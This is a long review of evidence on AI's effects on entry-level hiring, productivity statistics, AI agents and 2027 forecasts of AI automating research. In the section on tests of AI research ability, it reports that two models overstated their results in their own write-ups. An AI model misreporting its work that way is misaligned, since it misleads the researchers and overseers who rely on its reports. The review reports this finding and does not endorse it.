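A model that includes both AI exposure and remote work separates their effects mostly through occupations that are high on one and low on the other. Tellers are exposed to AI but work on site, while family therapists can work remotely but have relatively low exposure. There are few such occupations, so small differences in the data can change which explanation seems better. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Lambert and Schindler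 had used résumés instead of payrolls, and the two teams also defined "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the position and the worker's history.

The timing doesn't fit the remote-work explanation well either. Offices emptied in spring 2020, but the junior share of hiring fell sharply only from 2022. Lambert and Schindler could reply that firms needed time to learn how poorly beginners do when working remotely, and that hiring was frantic in 2021. Defenders of the AI explanation can make a similar argument about delayed adoption for 2024.

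Remote work and AI may also act together. David Deming, a Harvard economist, argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate tasks that computers could then handle. A manager who has learned to send a junior analyst written instructions can send the same instructions to a chatbot. If Deming is right, splitting the decline between remote work and AI makes little sense, because some of the jobs would have survived either change alone.

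### Education

Adjusting for education cuts the gap by at least half, for which there are two possible explanations. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt occupations that employ many graduates. For example, schools and universities taught badly during the pandemic, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. In that case, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. Alternatively, AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that degrees provide. Adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's own effect, and the larger estimate would be more accurate.

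The payroll records can't settle whether poorly taught graduates, rather than AI, explain the job losses among young workers. This is partly because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35 percent graduates, which leaves no large group of graduate jobs with little exposure to compare with financial analysts. Occupations with few graduates give a clearer test. Among these, the ones most exposed to AI lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, and poorly taught graduates can't explain that difference.

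EPI makes a different argument, based on education. It argues that AI is probably not the cause of rising unemployment among young people, because unemployment has risen over three years both for those with degrees and for those without, although graduates are much more likely to work in exposed occupations. This assumes that AI hurts graduates most. But in the payroll records, the gap between more and less exposed jobs is wider in occupations that employ few graduates, which could help produce the pattern EPI describes.

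Brookings lists further differences between occupations that these tests leave out, including exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers.

### Two earlier recessions

If the gap can open without generative AI, it is weak evidence of AI at work. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied today's exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermaths. They used government hiring records for 21 states and compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in the most exposed industries and in all others. The figures below convert their results to percentages:

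| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | 2021–22 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative decline of exposed young workers | 15% | 18% | 16% |

The bottom row shows how far the ratio of exposed to other jobs fell among the young, after allowing for its change among older workers. The fall is nearly the same in each period, even though generative AI did not exist in the first two. Young people in these industries seem to suffer whenever employers cut back on hiring.

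The rest of the table is less reassuring, because older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both recessions, while in the recent period their employment held up and may have grown slightly. The United States was also not in an official recession this time. Meng and Chen examined 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that did not overlap the recession, and the recent decline was well outside the usual range for those periods. The recent gap is therefore unusual except in a downturn. Either AI or a hiring slump confined to white-collar industries would fit this pattern.

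Meng and Chen also shuffled the exposure scores at random among industries within the same broad sector. About 12 percent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one. Much of the pattern may therefore come from some sectors doing badly overall, rather than from differences in AI exposure among the industries within them.

Together, these tests make AI an unlikely main cause of the decline in 2022 and early 2023. It is a more plausible cause of the widening since 2024, which the end of the pandemic boom and higher interest rates explain less well. Education and remote work remain serious alternative explanations for that period, so nobody can yet reliably estimate AI's share.

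### What a null result can rule out

Studies that find no clear effect on total employment often reassure people more than they should. How much reassurance such a study justifies depends on how large a loss it could have detected. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, worked this out from how much people use AI.

Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of those hours. For the dates that match the employment data, every 100 hours of AI use saved about 36 hours. Meng and Chen considered an extreme case, which they call full conversion, where employers turn all the saved time into lower employment. An occupation whose staff spent 10 percent of their time using AI would then lose about 3.6 percent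 of its jobs.

They compared this with their own estimate, from the government's household survey, of how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations between early 2022 and early 2026. They modelled the comparison on one by the Budget Lab at Yale. The more exposed occupations did about 1 percent better, but the margin of error ran from 5 percent worse to 8 percent better. On the same scale, the worst end of that range is a loss of 39 hours of work for every 100 hours of AI use. Full conversion would mean a loss of 36 hours, so the study can't exclude it. A second comparison, based on work by Bharat Chandar, can't exclude it either, because it allows a loss of up to 45 hours and full conversion would mean 35.

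If the assumptions hold, the data rule out job losses far beyond the time saved. If employers had cut 60 hours of work for every 100 hours of AI use, both comparisons should have shown it. The data are also compatible with no job losses and with job gains, so the result does not suggest that all the time saved turned into job losses.

Those assumptions are demanding. Meng and Chen suppose that:

- employment responds to an hour of AI use in the same way in every occupation;
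- people in occupations with higher exposure scores use AI proportionally more;
- the people in the survey of AI use resemble those in the employment survey;
- nothing else made exposed and unexposed occupations grow at different rates;
- AI use in exposed occupations doesn't affect employment in the others, for example because displaced workers move there.

The assumption about proportional use matters a great deal because 39 and 36 are so close. If AI use rose just over 10 percent more steeply with exposure than Meng and Chen assume, the data would exclude full conversion. In their rough check on 22 broad groups of occupations, however, use rose much less steeply than they assume. If that is right, the more and less exposed occupations differ less in actual AI use, and the null result excludes even less. Meng and Chen also chose some details after seeing the results. One version of the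 calculation at first seemed to exclude full conversion, but no longer did after they replaced 499 simulated samples with almost 2 million.

Better records can make a null result more informative. Using Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish findings, Meng and Chen roughly estimate that job losses among young workers were equivalent to at most about a third of the time AI saved. This estimate again requires assumptions, such as equal time savings for all users, but it would rule out the possibility that all the time saved in Denmark turned into job losses.

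### How losses stay hidden

A large gap in a small group barely changes total employment. Of every 1,000 workers at the firms in the American payroll study in November 2022, just under 100 were aged 22 to 25. By June 2026, the 19 percent gap amounted to a shortfall of about 12 jobs in that age group.

Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent over the same period, from 1,000 to 1,060, and would have reached 1,072 with the 12 missing jobs. The shortfall therefore slowed growth by 1.2 percentage points over 43 months, or about 0.03 points a month. This is an upper limit, because some of the young people who missed out took less exposed jobs and still count in the total. An effect this small would not be noticeable in the monthly employment figures, though young people looking for office work might notice it right away.

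A small loss spread over many workers is also hard to detect, because it can be smaller than a study's margin of error. Suppose AI has removed 2 percent of the jobs in the more exposed occupations, roughly the share of working time that people say AI saves. The margin of error in Meng and Chen's version of the Budget Lab comparison is about 6 percentage points. If researchers could repeat the study many times, most estimates would fall between a loss of 8 percent and a gain of 4 percent. Only about one study in 11 would find a statistically significant loss, and the others would usually report no clear effect.

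A loss would have to be about 9 percent for this method to detect it four times out of five. Detecting a 2 percent loss as reliably would require a margin of error less than a quarter as wide, which for a simple average would take about 20 times as much data. Interviewing more people might not be enough here, because the uncertainty comes largely from occupations growing and shrinking for reasons specific to each one, and there are only a few hundred occupations.

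### Data that would separate the explanations

Asking employers why they hire fewer beginners would be no more reliable than asking them why they lay people off, so researchers need records of what firms did.

Meng and Chen call for data that link each employer's use of AI to its later decisions about recruiting, replacing people who leave, and ending jobs. The Stanford team can't match its payroll records to data on AI adoption because the firms are anonymous. The records would also need to show who works remotely to settle the dispute with Lambert and Schindler. For the null results, the most useful addition would be a survey that measures hours of AI use by occupation for the same population as the employment figures.

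Job advertisements describe the tasks in a job, which payroll records leave out. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used language models to identify the tasks in 9.4 million American advertisements and judge which of them AI could do. From the third quarter of 2023, the advertised jobs contained fewer such tasks. Changes in which jobs firms advertised explained 52 percent of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs explained 39.5 percent. Higher interest rates could easily change which jobs firms advertise, but they give an employer little reason to remove tasks that AI can do from a job it still wants to fill. The changes within jobs are therefore a more specific sign of AI, though task descriptions had also been changing before ChatGPT.

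Even with detailed records, comparisons between firms could mislead because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A large company could avoid this problem by introducing AI agents in a randomly chosen half of its offices and tracking how many beginners each half hired. Both halves would face the same interest rates, taxes and supply of graduates, and with enough offices their remote-work habits would be similar too. The experiment would show whether AI reduced entry-level hiring at that company, but not whether competitors hired fewer beginners because they lost business to it.

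## How fast AI's abilities turn into economic effects

Cautious and alarmed forecasters can both accept that AI's effects on employment are small in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, think obstacles outside the models will slow its effects on the economy for decades. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks AI may be able to do all office work before 2028. The two groups disagree about how long new abilities take to affect the economy and whether better AI will remove the causes of the delay.

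For AI to affect prices and jobs, people have to use it, it has to save them time, and they have to use that time to produce something customers want. Employers then have to change their prices or staffing. Today's small effects are a fair guide to the future if AI isn't much help, but they could grow quickly if one of these steps is holding back a large gain and that obstacle is removed.

### Use and time saved

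Many American firms use AI, but few use it heavily, according to a survey of executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The executives perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports the view of Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, that perhaps 10 percent of firms have learned to get large gains from AI. He says most have not yet used it on any scale, and some have become less productive because they pay staff to work out how to use it. He therefore expects gains to grow even if the models stop improving.

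The best evidence on time saved comes from software development. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an assistant that suggested the next lines of code completed 26 percent more tasks, with a likely range of about 6 to 46 percent. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026), a review, reports that most studies of other tasks, such as writing and customer support, find gains of 15 to 50 percent.

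A well-known exception is a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. When METR later repeated the trial, many developers did not want to work without AI. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so they held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR (2026) therefore thinks its new estimate probably understates the true gain. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

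Researchers can instead ask people how much AI helps them, but the answers are hard to trust. In a METR (2026) survey, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while typical estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People may use AI partly for work that wasn't worth doing before, which would explain the gap. Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. When Anthropic used a staff survey to assess how much its own models speed up research, METR (2026) objected that the survey was small and that people judge such gains badly.

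### From code to finished software

Developers can write code much faster without finishing much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of the three generations of tools: software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

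| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent, the figure that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose a product depends equally on code and review. At that elasticity, doubling the code without adding review raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises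 it by 26 percent, which is about the most that extra code alone can achieve.

The limit can change, however. Line completion alone raised software releases by 10 percent, so the effect has roughly tripled as the tools have taken on more of the job. It may keep growing if agents take over reviewing too.

Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, which can be valuable without attracting the public.

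*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined such software, among other things, at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change.

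The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month. The announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, then kept rising with experience to about 1.5 times its earlier level, after allowing for changes that affected everyone. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Pull requests also became larger, so developers are unlikely to have raised their output by splitting work into smaller pieces. Most of the gain came in newer projects, with hardly any in old code.

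Each of the company's reviewers handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the company may have overcome the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe. But people may also have stopped checking carefully, and some faults take longer than a few months to appear. Scientific American describes other studies in which developers using AI released more software but worked longer hours and fixed more problems afterwards.

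The company's result is probably near the upper end of what firms achieved in that period. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools and had promised to double the number that the researchers measured. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, so the study can't establish the exact size of the effect. Even if AI did double pull requests, that doesn't show how much more the company sold.

### What the productivity figures show

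Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In American business outside farming, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. Output grew at the same rate, and hours didn't change. An annual rate is how much something would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so actual growth in those three months was about 1.2 percent.

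Growth over longer periods is less dramatic. Productivity was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, which is faster than the 1.5 percent of 2007–2019 but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Estimates for single quarters are also unreliable. A month earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had put the same quarter's growth at 3.6 percent.

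Productivity growth picked up too early for AI to be the main cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity and that most of the pickup came before generative AI spread. They think most of the AI transition probably still lies ahead. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to investment and heavier use of existing equipment and workers.

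Furman estimated in July that AI had added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. Productivity had grown by roughly 14 percent over that period, or about 2.1 percent a year, so AI would account for about 1/28 of the growth. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, saw no "AI miracle". By his calculation, firms in 2026 were getting less output from the same workers and equipment. He said this before the strong third quarter, which makes his account of 2026 look too gloomy.

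AI's effects may be easier to see in particular industries. Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's average since 2010 was 7.7 percent a year. But it employs only 1.8 percent of American workers, and new data centres raise its output per worker even if nobody there works faster with AI.

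*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found that AI raised productivity across industries, but the result was weaker under other assumptions about timing. In March, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, though it found gains of about 30 percent in two uses (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*).

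AI has so far raised some prices, although optimists about jobs count on it to lower them. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips, and that software has also become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. The increases were large enough to raise overall inflation.

Companies may also keep the savings instead of lowering prices. American non-financial corporations earned 18.7 percent more profit per unit of output in the third quarter than a year earlier, and workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI is only one possible cause of these changes.

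### Acemoglu's low estimate

The best-known argument that AI's effects will stay small comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated what AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and more equipment don't explain. The main calculation multiplies three numbers:

share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating within ten years × saving in total cost on those tasks = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

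Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over a decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He thought even this might be too high because early experiments tested easy tasks, and he lowered it to 0.53 percent after allowing for harder ones.

The formula is reasonable, but its inputs are old. The cost savings came from experiments with early AI tools, and the 23 percent figure came from a study of computer vision, not language models. If agents doubled both the share of tasks worth automating and the saving on each task, the productivity gain would be about 2.6 percent over ten years, four times Acemoglu's estimate but less than 0.3 percentage points a year. Much faster growth would require something the calculation leaves out, such as AI that speeds up scientific research or creates new products.

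Acemoglu's critics expect such effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), the National Academies found minimal effects on national productivity so far but thought they could be quite large this decade, because AI applies to so many tasks. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI resembles both electricity, which improved many industries, and the microscope, which improved research itself. They add that economies have historically been slow to absorb such inventions. Acemoglu's ten-year total could therefore be too low even if growth in 2027 is modest.

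### Agents and job advertisements

Most of the studies behind Acemoglu's inputs tested chatbots. Agents might have larger effects because they can carry out a whole task. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 400 AI models. Agents' share of the tokens (pieces of text) that models processed there rose from 8.5 percent in September 2025 to 76.8 percent a year later, and the number of tokens agents used rose about 200-fold.

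To find out which companies were most exposed to agents, Borri and colleagues looked at share prices. For each company they used 26 weeks of data to estimate:

weekly return = constant + (exposure × growth in agents' token use) + (market effect × return on the whole stock market) + remainder

A company has high exposure if its shares tend to do better than expected from the overall market's movements in weeks when the use of agents grows quickly. The method assumes that investors collectively know something about which companies agents will affect. The more exposed companies mentioned agents more often in later financial reports and calls with investors, but high exposure doesn't show that a company uses them.

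The researchers then matched 34.8 million American job advertisements to 1,784 listed companies. They fixed each company's exposure at its level just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, its programming agent, on 29 September 2025. Over the next six months, the number of advertisements grew 4.73 percent less at companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. The comparison adjusts for industry, size, profitability and several other differences between companies. Before the release, exposure had no clear connection with growth in advertisements. Within the same occupation the difference was 3.28 percent, so it does not come only from exposed companies hiring for different kinds of jobs.

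The drop was concentrated in jobs below senior level. These estimates also allow for a company's exposure to AI in general:

| Type of advertisement | Difference in growth per standard deviation of exposure |
|---|---|
| Senior titles | −0.4%, could be chance |
| All other titles | −4.5% |
| Six or more years of experience | +1.5%, could be chance |
| Less than six years of experience | −4.9% |

The lag in advertisements extends beyond jobs for beginners. In a version of the analysis that uses only exposure to agents, advertisements with junior titles lagged by 3.5 percent and all others by 4.6 percent, a difference that could be chance. About four-fifths of the advertisements are for neither junior nor senior titles, so most of the missing ones are for jobs in between. In the American payroll records, by contrast, the losses are concentrated among workers aged 22 to 25.

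Several features of the exposure measure call for caution:

- OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's AI tokens, and its customers may not resemble those who use agents through a company's own subscription.
- The 26 weeks before the release include an odd episode. Agents' token use on OpenRouter more than doubled between April and May 2025, then fell by almost half in June. Companies whose shares happened to move with this surge could get high exposure scores for reasons unrelated to agents. Borri and colleagues got similar results with periods of 20 to 34 weeks, but all of these include at least part of the episode.
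- The industry with the highest exposure is consumer durables, such as cars and furniture, which is hard to square with a technology that mainly does office work.
- Exposure alone explains less than 1 percent of the differences between companies in how their advertising changed. An average effect can still be real, but other things mostly determine how much companies advertise.

The timing also raises doubts that agents are replacing workers. If they were, one would expect the difference in job advertisements to grow as agents are used more. The monthly difference reached 7.6 percent in January 2026, when agents used 30 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. By June their share had reached 64 percent, but the difference had shrunk to 5.4 percent. Borri and colleagues could reply that the monthly estimates are imprecise and that exposure measured in September 2025 becomes outdated.

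The study covers only listed companies, which post about 18 percent of American job advertisements, and it measures advertisements rather than hires. It compares companies with one another, so it can't show how many advertisements AI agents removed overall. Advertised pay did not fall. Even so, this is the first broad evidence that the spread of agents coincided with weaker demand for staff, and it gives some reason to doubt that findings from the chatbot years will hold for agents.

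### The forecast for 2027

The fastest forecasts depend on AI speeding up its own development. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, after 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the models' combined score on a set of tests rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

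METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The AI Futures Project used this guess to estimate AI's contribution. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the project's most aggressive model had given AI less than a 4 percent chance of speeding up progress this much by November.

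In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than swap it for a team of the best people. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Before the update, even the most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

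They reached these dates in several ways. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, while extending staff estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to versions that match METR's figure, gives February 2027. These results support one another less than they seem to, because most rely on METR's estimate or on what staff say about themselves. METR believes that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, but it removed the evidence for this from the public report.

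The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised that figure to 75 percent. In April, Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecast hardly changed in August but moved sharply in November. People who forecast slower progress have made mistakes too. Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes a January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete in 2026 that already looked too cautious by early March.

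Tests of AI's research ability give reasons for doubt. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. In an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

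These tests cover only a few tasks, and AI may speed up a laboratory without inventing anything if it runs experiments that people choose. The tests are stronger evidence against AI doing research without people than against AI making research faster. The amount of code written is also a poor measure of progress towards research without people. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive, but other METR staff disagree. The inference depends heavily on the extra code being as useful as the old, and the GitHub developers produced much more code but only slightly more releases.

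### What official data could show by 2028

A superhuman AI researcher inside one company would not appear in national statistics immediately, but the effect would show up clearly if firms then used such AI widely. If AI took over a tenth of all paid working hours and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 11 percent. None of the forecasters below has said exactly what would prove them wrong, so the last column gives, for each, a result they would find hard to explain.

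| View | What it implies for American data | Hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | If firms quickly adopt AI that can do all office work, productivity growth far above 5% over a full year | Growth of 2–3% in 2028 with stable office employment |
| Furman | Productivity growth of about 2.5% a year | A return to 1.5%, or several years above 5% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual change, with no sudden break in 2027 or 2028 | Office employment falling quickly across many industries while output grows |
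| Acemoglu | AI adds less than 0.1 points a year to total factor productivity | A large, lasting rise led by the industries that use AI most |

By 2028, official data could show that a forecast of explosive growth was wrong, but they could hardly show whether Acemoglu or Furman was right. Between November and December 2026, the estimate of productivity growth over the previous year rose from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. That revision is more than four times the annual effect Acemoglu expects from AI. Furman's 2.5 percent is also close to the long-run average of 2.2 percent.

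The results of some bets also won't show what effect AI had. Erik Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon have bet $400 on productivity growth in the 2020s, according to Marketplace (2025). Brynjolfsson wins if it averages more than 1.8 percent a year. Given growth so far, he needs less than 1 percent a year through 2029, but much of the growth that put him ahead came before most firms used generative AI.

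The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish its first figures for late 2026 on 4 February 2027, and those for all of 2028 should follow in early 2029. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher can be checked sooner, at the end of 2027. If AI companies are still competing to hire human researchers then, the forecast was wrong, at least about the date.
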